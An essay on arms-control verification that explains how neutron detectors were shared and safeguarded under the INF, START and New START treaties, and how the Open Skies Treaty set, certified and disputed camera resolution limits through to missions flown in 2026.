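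Opening a canister revealed more than a neutron count did, so the detector spared the host from having to open every one. It could not fully replace opening canisters, because it measured the warheads and not the missile. An SS-20 with two of its three warheads removed might have looked much like an SS-25. As a partial safeguard, after measuring every canister, the inspectors could select one more for the host to open, whatever the readings. If one of nine canisters hid an SS-20, a random choice would find it one time in nine, and five such inspections would have about a 45 percent chance of finding it. But the inspectors chose after seeing all the readings, so they could pick the canister with the most unusual one.

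### The host buys a copy

The Soviet side worried that the detector might do more than count neutrons. The memorandum let Soviet personnel study one unit in private, but did not let them be alone with any unit that would be used in inspections.

The Americans had to bring three complete devices into the country, and the Soviet side chose one and bought it. The memorandum did not limit what the Soviet side could do with the device, so it could presumably take the device apart completely. It had 30 days after receiving the device to tell the Americans whether they could use that model in inspections.

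Buying one unit gave the Soviet side only limited protection, because if the Americans had hidden a recorder in just one of the three, there was a two-in-three chance that the Soviet side would buy one of the others. The Soviet side could therefore also examine the two remaining devices for up to five days, partly dismantling them by nondestructive methods with the Americans present. Owning a unit presumably made this easier, since the Soviet side knew what the inside should look like. An altered chip might still have passed, and replacement devices that arrived later went through only the five-day examination.

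The Americans had the opposite worry, that Soviet technicians would change the devices while they had them open. The Americans could watch the examination and test the devices afterwards. The devices then stayed at the point of entry, the airport where inspectors arrived, in containers with American locks and seals, inside a storeroom that neither side could open alone. An arriving inspection team had up to four hours to check the seals and the devices. It also brought fresh batteries and its own calibration source, so the Soviet side could not rig a detector to suit a source it held.

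This arrangement eased the dispute over who examines a device last, because the host privately examined a unit that would never go near a missile. MacArthur and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in 2012, except that the inspector takes a copy home.

Two concerns remained. A state that owned a copy of the detector could spend as long as it liked working out how to fool it, for instance with shielding that brought an SS-20's readings down into the band. The host might also defeat the seals and alter the detector. Testing it with a calibration source would show that it still responded to neutrons, but would not reveal a change that took effect only in front of a missile.

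The fallback rules also left the Soviet side with some risk. If either side found that someone had tampered with all the containers, the inspection team could use a device it had just brought, once the host had examined it under the ordinary rules for inspection equipment. An inspector with bad intentions could have claimed tampering to bring in a device the host had little time to study.

The host decided at the airport whether inspectors could use other portable equipment. If the escorts concluded that an item was not on the agreed list, or could do something unconnected with the inspection, the American team leader could explain why it was appropriate. If the escorts remained unconvinced, the item went back on the plane or into locked storage, the inspection went ahead without it, and both leaders recorded their views for their governments to review. At Votkinsk, by contrast, the parties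 had left open who could establish that a machine had an improper function. Missing equipment could weaken an inspection. If inspectors could not measure or weigh a container because they had failed to bring agreed equipment, or because it broke through no fault of the host, the host did not have to prove by other means that the container held no banned missile.

### Showing that an object is not nuclear

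Inspectors under START, signed in 1991, took the same measurements with the detector for a different purpose, according to Sandia Lab News. INF inspectors had compared one warhead with another. START inspectors used the detector on objects that the host declared non-nuclear, such as certain air-launched cruise missiles, to confirm that they emitted no more neutrons than the surroundings did.

The procedure is in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, the text of the treaty's Annex 15. A member of the host's escort takes two background counts at least ten metres from the object, and the parties average them to get a background value B. They then calculate a comparison number:

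comparison number = B + 4√B, rounded up

If B is 400 counts, the comparison number is 480. The inspectors choose up to four points along the cruise missile or its container, and the escort takes two readings at each. If the average at every point is no higher than the comparison number, the inspection of that object ends. If any average is higher, the object is subject to further inspection.

The factor of four sets the false alarm rate. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count that averages B varies by about √B from one reading to the next. Averaging two readings reduces that variation, but the background and object averages both vary, so their difference varies by about √B again. A lawful object would therefore fail only if it exceeded its expected value by four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tries at a single point. The high threshold also makes the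 test less sensitive. With a background of 400, an object would have to add about 115 counts in 150 seconds for the test to catch it 95 percent of the time.

The escort chose where to measure the background, so a dishonest host could pick a place where it was high. If the background was 100 where the object stood but 440 at the chosen spot, the comparison number would rise from 140 to 524, and the object could emit many more neutrons without failing. To limit this, the parties rejected any background average above 450 counts, which kept the comparison number to about 535 at most.

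Shielding was a bigger problem under START than under INF. An INF canister failed if it gave off too few neutrons or too many, but a START object passed if it gave off few, so a host could benefit from blocking them. The parties therefore added a check on containers. The escort put the calibration source inside the container, measured from outside, and then repeated the measurement at the same distance without the container. If the container blocked neutrons, the readings would differ. Neither the neutron measurement nor the container check helps detect a warhead made without plutonium, because highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons.

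START's test protected secrets better than INF's. A non-nuclear object produced only a background count, so the test revealed something about a warhead only if the host had lied. The parties kept most of the INF rules for examining the equipment, including the 30 days to reply. The host could now buy or just examine one of each item in the kit except the calibration source, and the inspectors could not bring other sets until the host gave permission.

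New START was more favourable to the host. If the host said that an object on the front of a missile, or on a heavy bomber, was non-nuclear, the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* required it to show this "to the satisfaction of the inspectors" but let it decide whether to use a neutron detector. The detector could do the arithmetic automatically and display the result, but the host could ask for the same calculation by hand. The host had the stronger interest in checking the program, because an error could have made a lawful object look like a hidden warhead. For the warheads themselves, inspectors counted shapes under covers.

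Sandia later built a lighter, more rugged version of the detector. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors had recently used it in Russia for the first time. They had little time to use it before both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspections had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, ending each side's right to bring neutron detectors onto the other's missile bases.

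Work on the method has continued without a treaty. In March 2023 UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and the Swiss armed forces held a mock inspection at a former military site in Menzingen. *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023) describes the exercise. The team measured gamma rays as well as neutrons. To keep the gamma measurements from revealing too much, it used instruments that gave minimal output, showed no spectra and stored no data.

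## How Open Skies set and tested its resolution limits

The neutron detector could not record energy, so it protected a warhead's secrets wherever inspectors carried it. An aerial camera is harder to limit because it captures more detail the lower it flies. A lens that shows a tank as a dark oblong from 10,000 metres may show its hatches from 1,000. The Treaty on Open Skies therefore set a minimum height for using each camera, and its parties agreed on a test to find that height.

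The treaty let each party fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over the whole territory of the other parties, up to a yearly quota. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, trace the idea to 1955, when President Eisenhower suggested aerial photography to the Soviet Union to calm fears of surprise attack, and Moscow soon turned him down. President George H. W. Bush proposed it again in 1989 for both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and 26 states signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992. Russia ratified it only in 2001, and it took effect on January 1, 2002. It had 34 parties by 2018, but the United States and Russia have since left.

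The host, which the treaty calls the observed party, is the state the aircraft flies over. The inspector is the state that sends the flight. Its team normally had 96 hours after arriving to finish the flight.

### Why 30 centimetres

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (Federation of American Scientists copy) limits film and video cameras to a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared line scanners, which map the heat that objects give off, and 3 metres for synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud.

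According to Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, the negotiators chose the limits so that sensors could identify military vehicles, aircraft and infrastructure in general terms without revealing technical details such as the antenna on a tank. A tank's hull is roughly 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. At 30 centimetres, it spans about 23 units of resolution by 12, which is enough to tell it from a truck, while an antenna a few centimetres thick is about a tenth of a unit. At the radar's 3-metre resolution, the whole tank is about two units by one. Dunay and colleagues expect the radar to identify only large structures such as buildings, airports and ships.

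How much a host gave away also depended on what its rivals could already see. The United States and Russia had spy satellites, so a photograph of an airfield probably told either of them little new. States without satellites learned more, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* describes the flights as a way for them to take part in collecting data. When Dunay and colleagues were writing, the best commercial satellites had a resolution of 60 centimetres, but by 2018 they had matched the treaty's 30-centimetre limit for photographs. By this measure the 50-centimetre infrared limit gave away more, since Dunay and colleagues estimated that a satellite would need a mirror at least 5 metres across to match it.

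The host had other protections. It learned the flight path about 24 hours before take-off, which Spitzer considers long enough to alert secret sites and cover sensitive equipment. The aircraft could not circle a point or pass over it twice unless the host agreed. Sensors had to be models that any party could buy, so a host could study a copy at leisure, much as the Soviet side did with the neutron detector it bought.

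### Bars and pixels

The treaty defines ground resolution as the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which they can be told apart. The parties measure it by photographing a target with groups of black and white bars, where the bars in each group are narrower than those in the last. The ground resolution is the width of the narrowest bar that can still be seen as a separate bar in the photograph. Specialists in aerial photography often measure the combined width of a black bar and a white bar instead, so they would describe the treaty's 30 centimetres as 60.

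With a digital camera it is tempting to use a simpler measure, the patch of ground that one pixel covers:

pixel footprint = pixel width × height ÷ focal length

If a camera has pixels 10 micrometres (0.00001 metres) wide and a lens with a focal length of 100 millimetres, then from 3,000 metres each pixel covers 0.00001 × 3,000 ÷ 0.1 = 0.3 metres, or 30 centimetres, on the ground. With a 200-millimetre lens, each pixel would cover 15 centimetres from the same height, so the aircraft would have to climb to 6,000 metres to get back to 30 centimetres.

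A longer lens therefore lets the aircraft fly higher but gives the inspector no extra detail. The picture is no wider either, because the detector has the same number of pixels and each still covers 30 centimetres. To photograph a wider strip from a greater height, a camera needs a wide view, which a panoramic camera gets by sweeping from side to side. The parties' minimum specification for aircraft supplied by a host includes a panoramic camera for great heights and three framing cameras, which take ordinary single pictures, for lower ones. The panoramic camera must reach 30 centimetres from a height of at least 8,000 metres, where its 93-degree view covers a strip nearly 17 kilometres wide. The framing cameras must reach it from between 1,000 and 2,600 metres. With the minimum combined view of 70 degrees, they cover a strip at most about 3.6 kilometres wide, but they can work under cloud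 that would block the panoramic camera's view.

A sensor needs a pixel footprint slightly smaller than 30 centimetres to reliably achieve a ground resolution of 30 centimetres. If bars 30 centimetres wide line up exactly with pixels of the same size, the pixels alternate between black and white and the bars are easy to see. If the bars shift by half a pixel, each pixel takes in half a black bar and half a white one, and the whole pattern turns an even grey. The lens and the aircraft's motion also add some blur. The aircraft therefore has to fly a little lower than the simple formula suggests.

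Writers on the treaty often confuse the two measures. Spitzer lists the 30 centimetres as a "ground sampled distance", the usual name for the pixel footprint, and quotes the definition by bars in a footnote. The confusion would slightly benefit a host by keeping the aircraft higher than the treaty requires.

### Finding the minimum height

The black and white bars of a calibration target have more contrast than most things an inspector photographs. A camera that can resolve 20-centimetre black and white bars may not resolve 20-centimetre olive green objects on grass. The parties therefore had to agree on how much contrast to assume when applying the 30-centimetre limit.

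The states signed the treaty without settling the contrast between an object and its background for the resolution limits. According to the annexes in Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list (2004), the ratio had to be between 1.6:1 and 4:1, and a joint body, the Open Skies Consultative Commission, had until June 30, 1992 to fix it. The commission chose 2.3:1 a day before the deadline, in a decision published in the Dutch government's treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim*, 2002).

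The commission expressed contrast as a number called modulation. If the white bars are C times as bright as the black ones, the modulation K is (C − 1) ÷ (C + 1), so a contrast of 2.3:1 gives about 0.4. The formula for the minimum height is

Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [ H × (30 ÷ L) × (0.4 ÷ K)^0.45 ]

The aircraft passes over the target n times, where n is at least five. For each pass, H is the aircraft's height in metres, L is the width in centimetres of the narrowest bar an examiner can make out on the original negative, and K is the modulation that reached the film. Technicians measure K by comparing the image of the bars with a test strip they expose to 21 known steps of light before the flight.

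Suppose an aircraft flies over the target at 2,500 metres, the narrowest visible bar is 20 centimetres wide, and the target's contrast, K, is 0.6. That width grows in proportion to height, so it would reach 30 centimetres at 2,500 × 30 ÷ 20 = 3,750 metres. But the target has more contrast than the agreed 0.4, which makes the camera's resolution look finer than it would on an ordinary object. The last factor, about 0.83, corrects for this by lowering the height to about 3,120 metres. The certified minimum height for that combination of lens, filter and film is the mean of the corrected heights from all the passes.

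With the same camera and test results, a contrast of 4:1 would have made the minimum height about 54 percent greater than a contrast of 1.6:1. The agreed contrast of 2.3:1 gave a height close to the middle of that range. States that worried more about being photographed than about getting photographs had reason to want a higher contrast.

The method favours the inspector in two small ways. First, the bars come in steps. If a camera can just separate bars of 28 centimetres and the target offers only 30 and 27, the examiner records 30, and the resulting height is about 7 percent too low. Averaging five such passes does not remove the bias, because the error always goes in the same direction. Second, the certified height is based on a mean, so a camera flown at that height will do slightly better than 30 centimetres on some passes and slightly worse on others, although the treaty's phrase is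 "no better than 30 centimetres".

Radar needed a different test, because its resolution does not depend on height in the same way. The parties set out nine metal corner reflectors, which return the radar beam to its source and show up in the image as bright spots. A perfect radar would show each one as a point. Analysts measured how wide each spot was where its brightness had fallen to 0.707 of the peak, and the average width was the radar's resolution. This could be no finer than 3 metres, which the treaty equated with distinguishing two reflectors 5 metres apart. Radars on aircraft supplied by a host also had to be able to distinguish reflectors 6 metres apart. Otherwise, a host could have protected itself by supplying a bad radar.

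### From height above ground to altitude

The treaty sets a minimum height above the ground, but a pilot's altimeter works out altitude from air pressure. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) sets out how to convert between the two. Planners divide the route into legs, take the highest ground under each leg and add the minimum height. If the highest ground is 500 metres above sea level and the minimum height is 3,120 metres, the aircraft must stay at 3,620 metres above sea level. The inspector loses some detail over lower ground, so in a valley at 100 metres on the same leg, the resolution would be about 34 centimetres.

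Temperature also matters because cold air is denser, so on a cold day the aircraft is lower than its altimeter shows. If the air is 10 degrees colder than the standard atmosphere, the commission's formula adds 10/288 of the altitude, about 126 metres in this example. Without that correction, the camera would reach a resolution of about 28.8 centimetres over the highest ground. A similar correction allows for the day's air pressure.

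Air traffic controllers may require a standard altitude instead of the one calculated to give a resolution of 30 centimetres. The planners then choose the nearest standard altitude, above or below, which is normally within 150 metres. The resolution must stay between 25 and 35 centimetres. Flying 150 metres lower improves it by about 1.4 centimetres if the calculated altitude was 3,120 metres, and by 4.5 centimetres if it was 1,000 metres.

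The commission used the highest ground directly under the aircraft as its reference, but a panoramic camera also photographs ground far to the side. A mountain beside the route could be closer to the camera than anything below it. The decision leaves this problem to the host, which may propose changes to the flight if it thinks the terrain would make the resolution finer than the limit allows.

### Certifying an aircraft

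Before a type of aircraft could fly Open Skies missions, it and its sensors had to pass a certification examination. The state that owned the aircraft organised the examination, and any party could take part. Only one aircraft of each type and model needed certification, provided the others carried identical sensors.

The owner first sent technical data on each sensor to all the other parties. According to the Government of Canada's copy of the treaty, the data for a film camera included the focal length, exposure times, filters, types of film and the resolving power of the lens and film. Manufacturers' figures could not replace a test flight, because the listed resolving power assumes a contrast of 1000:1.

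The owner then announced a seven-day certification period at least 60 days in advance. Other parties had ten days to reply. Unless they agreed otherwise, at most 40 visitors could come, with at most four from any one state. At least 14 days before the start, the owner sent the participants a description of each part of each sensor, photographs of the sensors outside the aircraft, and operating instructions.

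The ground examination could last up to three eight-hour periods. Beforehand, the owner handed over specifications for the film and the machines that developed it, test data showing resolution at different heights, and a curve showing how much contrast the lens kept as detail got finer. The visitors could go anywhere in the aircraft, watch demonstrations and take measurements, and the owner had to open panels where necessary. They could bring video cameras, voice recorders and hand-held computers, and the owner could not look at their notes. The owner could check everything they brought aboard against a list and make sure they took it all away, so visitors had no chance to plant a device.

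The test flight followed in clear daylight. Beforehand, the visitors could go to the calibration target and check the bars with equipment the owner provided. The aircraft flew directly over the target and parallel to it while visitors on board watched the operators. Afterwards, the visitors could watch technicians unseal and develop the film.

Everyone who took part then analysed the results together and wrote a certification report, which set the minimum height for each camera. The aircraft could not fly missions until they all agreed on the report, so each participant had a veto. In 2018, the United States withheld its signature for about a week over two Russian aircraft with digital cameras. States that did not take part could not reject the findings. If no other state came, the aircraft's owner ran the test flight and wrote the report alone.

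The parties made nearly 400 test flights between the treaty's signature and its entry into force, and in 2002 the aircraft and sensors of 16 states passed certification. The 1996 Air Force paper *When better resolution is not good the treaty on open skies* describes engineers working to hit exactly the treaty's resolution in changing weather and flight conditions. Inspectors wanted to reach the limit as much as hosts wanted to enforce it, because any coarser picture would show less detail than the treaty allowed.

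### Checks before and during a flight

An inspector that wanted sharper pictures than the treaty allowed would have an incentive to make its camera do badly in the certification test. Suppose a camera can separate 20-centimetre bars from a certain height, but its owner sets the lens slightly out of focus so that it separates only 40-centimetre bars. The certified height would then be half what it should be, and with the focus corrected, the camera would reach 15 centimetres on every mission.

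The treaty made this difficult mainly by letting the host repeat the test. The host had to keep a calibration target near the airfield where it inspected arriving aircraft. It could demand a demonstration flight over that target before the mission, or ask the aircraft to pass over it during the mission so that the target's bars appeared among the mission's pictures. The host paid for the fuel and other supplies used on a demonstration flight it requested, unless the result led to the mission being cancelled. A small charge like this discourages frivolous demands but does little to deter a host with real suspicions.

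The other checks began when the aircraft landed. Each sensor had a cover or other device that stopped it working. The crew could remove or operate this device only from outside the aircraft, so nobody could take pictures on the way in and reseal the camera in flight. Both sides inspected the covers at arrival and departure. The host could also examine the sensors and the aircraft, but had to finish at least four hours before the mission began. It could bring non-destructive testing equipment, and the commission added a volt-ohm meter to the permitted equipment in June 1992. The aircraft could carry equipment for collecting or recording electronic signals only if its sensors or its own operation needed it.

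At least 24 hours before the flight, the inspector submitted a plan giving its route and heights that kept each sensor within its resolution limit. The host had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, but could not put any part of its territory off limits. During the flight, the host could have two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus a monitor at each sensor control station. The inspector could refuse the station monitors on small aircraft making short flights. If the aircraft had to descend because of weather or a technical fault, the host could forbid the use of any sensor below its minimum height.

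These arrangements avoided much of the dispute over who examines a device last. The host inspected the camera a few hours before use and then sat beside it, while the inspector's crew never had to give up custody of it. If host and inspector disagreed about whether a camera was within its limit, they could repeat the measurement in an afternoon if the weather held, an option the two sides at Votkinsk had lacked.

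If a sensor later seemed not to match the certified one, any party could notify the others. The owner had to correct any mismatch and, if asked, demonstrate the sensor the next time the aircraft was used. Unresolved disputes went to the commission, which decided by consensus, so the owner of the suspect aircraft could block a decision against it. The host's power to prohibit a flight that broke the rules was probably the stronger protection. The host had to explain the prohibition in writing to all the parties within seven days, and the cancelled flight did not count against either side's quota.

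### Copies for every party

The treaty barred aircraft from transmitting data in flight. After landing, both sides watched as each roll of film or reel of tape went into a sealed container. The inspecting country could develop film at home within ten days of leaving, or have it developed in the host country within three days of the aircraft's arrival at the point of exit. The side that wasn't developing the film could send two officials to watch the unsealing, developing and copying. If the inspecting country flew the film home, it had to carry the host's officials for free when seats were available.

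The host could then have a copy of everything, made directly from the originals. If two identical cameras had been running, the host chose one of the two original negatives and the inspector kept the other. When the host supplied the aircraft, the inspector chose. Any other party could also order copies from the inspector, but had to tell the host which pictures it had requested.

Sharing the pictures supported the resolution limit because they showed how sharp the camera was. A host that knew the width of its runway markings could check its copy against them. The film also carried the date, the time of each frame and the aircraft's recorded height, so the host could compare each picture with what the camera should have captured from that height. An inspector that flew too low therefore had to give the host the evidence, and other states could order the same pictures. At Votkinsk, by contrast,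 the inspectors erased any scan that covered too much.

Sharing the images has a drawback for the host, because its neighbours and its rivals' allies can also see them. A resolution limit that would suit two superpowers with good satellites must therefore be acceptable to the host when every treaty party can see the images. Dunay and colleagues see this sharing as a benefit, because no state has a monopoly on the information.

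The host could not tell from copies of the data whether an inspector had also recorded data in secret. To prevent that, it relied on its inspection of the aircraft, its monitors on board and the rule against other recording equipment. A hidden recorder would have been of little use with a film camera, since the picture existed only on the film. A recorder could copy the electronic signal from a video camera or radar, but the copy would be no sharper than the sensor allowed.

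### Snow, clear air and sharpened film

The certified height guarantees a resolution of 30 centimetres only for an object with the agreed contrast. Rearranging the commission's formula gives the finest detail the same camera could resolve from that height at other contrasts.

| Contrast that reaches the film | Modulation | Narrowest separable bar at the minimum height |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6:1 | 0.23 | 38 cm |
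| 2.3:1 | 0.40 | 30 cm |
| 4:1 | 0.60 | 25 cm |
| 10:1 | 0.82 | 22 cm |
| 1000:1 | 1.00 | 20 cm |

A dark vehicle on fresh snow may be ten times darker than its surroundings, so an inspector flying over Russia in winter could legally get a resolution nearer 22 centimetres than 30. The real figure would be somewhat coarser, because air normally scatters light and reduces contrast. The last row is a theoretical limit. Even combined with a permitted 150-metre descent from 1,000 metres, it gives about 17 centimetres, still several times the thickness of a tank's antenna.

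Weather mostly works against the inspector, because haze lowers contrast and the certified height is not reduced to compensate. The test corrects for haze on the day of certification, because technicians measure the contrast that reached the film, not the contrast of the paint on the ground. But on an exceptionally clear day, more of the contrast on the ground reaches the camera, and the planning rules do not require the aircraft to fly higher.

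Ground resolution also doesn't capture everything a photograph can reveal. It measures whether two objects look separate, not whether a single object is visible. A bright wire much thinner than 30 centimetres can leave a faint streak on film, so an antenna might be visible even though its shape is not. Open Skies cameras also routinely took overlapping pictures, which let analysts see the ground in three dimensions and work out the heights of objects despite the limit on horizontal detail.

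Later processing is a harder problem because the test relies on what a person can see on the original negative. An analyst can scan the negative and use a computer to strengthen fine detail that the lens blurred but did not erase. Dunay and colleagues illustrate two ways to do this, inverse filtering and Wiener filtering. Both amplify film grain along with the detail, and neither can recover what the lens lost completely, so the gain is limited. The treaty does not restrict how an inspector may process a copy at home, and such a restriction would be very hard to enforce.

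These gaps probably mattered little for the secrets the negotiators had in mind. Sharpening a picture from 30 centimetres to 20 does not reveal the details of an antenna, and it tells an inspector only a little more about a tank. The gaps would matter much more if the secret detail were only slightly smaller than the limit.

The test also depended on examining a negative. Digital cameras produce no negative, and their software can alter the picture before anyone sees it. The commission agreed on rules for certifying digital cameras in May 2010, after several years of work by its sensor experts.

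## The Open Skies dispute over digital cameras

The Open Skies parties had little choice about giving up film. *Transition to the Digital Future* (Simmons, 2010) reports that by June 2010 Kodak had announced it was discontinuing two of the three film types it made for their flights. Scott Simmons, an American, chaired the working group of sensor experts that advised the Open Skies Consultative Commission, and his government was an early supporter of digital cameras. Over the next ten years the United States twice held up approval of Russian digital equipment, then left the treaty over a different complaint.

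### Why digital cameras are harder to limit

In the commission's test for film, a person looked for the narrowest visible bar on an original negative. Orych (2015), in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*, argues that nobody can improve the resolution of a film image after developing it, whereas software can improve a digital one in several ways. This overstates the difference, since an analyst can scan a negative and sharpen the scan, although digital cameras did make some new methods possible.

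Some leading manufacturers sold aerial cameras that record the ground one line at a time as the aircraft moves forward. These cameras often had two rows of detectors, offset by half a pixel. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the first row measures brightness at 0, 30 and 60 centimetres, and the second at 15, 45 and 75. Software that merges the rows has a measurement every 15 centimetres, which according to Orych almost doubles the resolution. An inspector could have certified such a camera with merging switched off, then switched merging on during a mission and taken pictures nearly twice as sharp as the limit allowed.

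Some digital sensors are designed to resolve detail finer than a pixel. The working group found no physical way to disable this feature that other states could check, so it excluded all such sensors. It later banned all optical line scanners because correcting the geometry of their pictures takes so much processing that other states would have struggled to control it.

Raw data caused another problem. In many colour cameras each pixel records only red, green or blue, and software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. Anyone who keeps the raw file can process it with better software years later. The file is also easy to copy, so a hidden recorder could save everything the camera captured.

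A host also cannot tell how sharp a camera's pictures will be just by looking at it. Romania built a system of eight digital cameras for Open Skies, and Ciobanu, Kemper and colleagues (2022), in *Using the Open Skies Multi Sensor System for Military Observation Missions*, report using two of them to take 15-centimetre pictures for a motorway project. Those cameras have 40-millimetre lenses and pixels 3.76 micrometres wide, so a pixel covers 30 centimetres from about 3,190 metres, the height the system's builders planned for treaty missions, and 15 centimetres from about 1,600. The sharpness of film pictures also depended on height, but with a digital camera the host has to check software settings as well.

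### What the parties could keep

The working group resumed in 2005 after more than seven years of inactivity, according to the *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010) by the OSCE, the European security organisation in Vienna that hosts the commission. The group agreed on a common file format that year. In 2008 it questioned seven camera manufacturers, and the United States flew several digital cameras over a calibration target in Ohio and gave every member the pictures.

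The treaty let the commission update an existing category of sensor without asking national parliaments to ratify an amendment. The commission therefore placed digital still cameras in the treaty's video category, which already had a resolution limit of 30 centimetres. It adopted the main rules in May 2010, but the first certification took place only in September 2013.

The experts ran experiments on whether processing could get around the limit. A digital system often joins images from several lenses, and the overlapping strips might have been sharper than the rest. A Polish team collected more than 2,000 readings from almost 110 observers and found no difference. American experts tested different ways of filling in the missing colours and found that the choice of method had no significant effect on resolution. Because examiners would now look for the bars on a screen, the group also studied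 how the monitor, graphics card and viewing software affected their readings.

Spitzer (2019) describes the resulting certification procedure in *Cooperative transparency*. Before formal certification, a state makes lengthy test flights to find the permitted heights. It then gives the other parties documentation of its sensors and processing software, demonstrates the procedure to them and answers their remaining questions.

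After a mission, officials seal the aircraft's storage drives and take them to a processing station. Technicians, with experts from both sides present, turn the raw data into finished images in the Open Skies Digital Data Exchange Format (OSDDEF). These files contain the pictures and the required flight data, and they are the only files anyone may keep. The technicians copy them for both sides, check the copies, erase everything else and check the erasure. Romania's crew also deletes the software and operating system, and reinstalls both before the next mission.

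This gives the host more protection than the erasure rule at Votkinsk did, because it covers every file and both sides watch the whole process. It still can't reveal a copy on a device that nobody has found.

The finished files are also digital, so analysts can still sharpen them back home. Orych writes that the experts aimed to keep the resolution from ever being better than 30 centimetres, "even using currently known image processing techniques". That covered the techniques known by 2013, but states can keep the files and try newer methods on them, although the finished images may already have lost some of the detail in the raw data.

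### Russia's camera and the American objections

Russia was the first to present a digital system. A small Moscow company built it from consumer-camera chips and lenses, with forty small cameras grouped for different heights. Metal covers could block the lenses a mission did not need, which gave the host a visible limit. In September 2013, 58 experts from 22 states came to Russia to examine the system. Orych calls the event "slightly problematic" but a success in the end.

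The United States then took eight months to sign the certification document. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies that were suspicious of how much information the camera could gather. Officials who argued that 30-centimetre resolution means the same for a digital camera as for film eventually prevailed, and Russia flew the first digital mission over Poland in July 2014.

The dispute became public in 2016, when Russia asked to put digital cameras on the Tu-154 jet it used over the United States. The Air Force worried that later processing could sharpen the pictures beyond the 30-centimetre limit, according to *Visibility as a Virtue* by Teledyne Imaging, part of the company group that supplied cameras for the American digital system. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command, said that better optics would help Russia make up for weaknesses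 in its satellites, the Congressional Research Service reported.

The experts' experiments had partly answered the Air Force's worry. Haney's worry applied even if Russia followed every rule. If Russian satellites were poor, Moscow could learn something new from a lawful 30-centimetre photograph, and digital cameras would add colour.

Supporters of the treaty replied that Russia was using commercially available cameras within the agreed limit, and that commercial satellites took sharper pictures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Treaty on Open Skies* gives the resolution of commercial satellite images as 25 centimetres. Spitzer wrote in 2019 that Open Skies pictures were comparable to those of the best commercial satellites but not better.

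This is a good reply to the fear that Russia would see finer detail, but it is weaker on other points. The American government had strictly limited where companies could take high-resolution satellite pictures, so Russia could not necessarily buy one of every site. An aircraft can also fly below cloud and photograph 30 to 50 military sites in one mission, for less than the same number of satellite images would cost. Supporters value these advantages for smaller states without satellites, but Russia gets them too.

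On June 28, 2016, the United States authorised a flight by a Russian jet with the digital equipment. That February, it had awarded a contract worth about $37 million to fit its own two Open Skies aircraft with digital cameras.

### The 2018 refusal

In September 2018 Russia presented two new Tu-214 aircraft for certification at Kubinka, near Moscow. They carried the same type of camera that the parties had already certified on two older Russian aircraft. On September 11 every delegation except the American one signed the document. The United States announced on September 19 that it was prepared to sign, and it submitted its signature on September 26 without explaining the delay.

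A new sensor could not have been the reason, though a new aircraft can still raise questions about wiring, mountings or hidden equipment. Politics may have contributed. A month earlier, President Trump had signed a defence budget law that blocked money for new American Open Skies aircraft and sensors unless he certified that he had imposed penalties on Russia for violating the treaty. Those violations concerned where aircraft could fly, not the cameras they carried.

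### The flight restrictions and the withdrawals

Russia limited where others could fly in several ways. From 2010 it refused flights within 10 kilometres of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it had recognised as states. The treaty keeps aircraft 10 kilometres from the border of any state outside it, but the other parties still considered both regions part of Georgia. Spitzer thinks the inspectors lost little coverage there, because a panoramic camera flown high enough can photograph well beyond 10 kilometres.

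The restriction over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, hurt them more. In June 2014 Russia capped flights there at 500 kilometres, claiming that a single flight could still photograph up to 98 percent of the region. To do that, an aircraft would have to photograph a strip about 30 kilometres wide, with no overlap and no distance lost in turning, because Kaliningrad covers 15,125 square kilometres. The widest strip that Spitzer lists for the American film cameras is 23.2 kilometres, enough for about three quarters of the region. If cloud forced an aircraft down to 1,500 metres, the Romanian cameras would photograph a strip about 3.5 kilometres wide, or 12 percent of the region.

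The United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty in June 2017. It then restricted Russian flights over Hawaii and closed some airfields to overnight stops, and Russia closed three of its own airfields to American flights. On May 22, 2020, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. According to SWP, a research institute in Berlin, the secretaries of state and defense cited the Kaliningrad limit and the strip along Georgia's disputed borders. The withdrawal took effect that November.

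The record supports the stated grounds for the U.S. withdrawal better than it supports a hidden objection to sensors, though some officials who disliked Russia's cameras were probably glad to see the flights end. The United States had eventually signed every Russian certification, while the dispute over Kaliningrad had gone on for six years without a settlement. The parties could repeat an agreed test for cameras, but they had no such test for whether Abkhazia was a state.

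The withdrawal also put the American digital camera programme on hold. The Air Force had declared the system ready for operational testing in the same month that the government gave notice. The Biden administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin the treaty, and on June 7 President Putin signed the law taking Russia out (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). By that December, 32 states remained, according to Germany's Foreign Office.

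### Who flies in 2026

The remaining parties still fly over one another. Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced at least four missions over its territory between May and September 2026. Avaz's *Najavljen promatrački let nad Bosnom i Hercegovinom po Ugovoru „Otvoreno nebo“* (2026) reported the first, in Germany's A319OH, a converted Airbus airliner, with Croatia, France, Czechia and Hungary taking part. RTV Slon's *Ministarstvo odbrane BiH najavilo nadzorni let od 15. do 19. juna* (2026) reported that a Turkish aircraft was due in June with British and Slovak delegations.

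Canada and Germany planned to use the A319OH again from August 31, along with Norway and Sweden, according to Mondo's *Njemački „erbas“ od ponedjeljka nad BiH*. Romania's An-30 was to follow a week later with the Benelux countries, Spain and Portugal, according to RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (2026). Before each flight, Bosnian specialists were to inspect the certified sensors.

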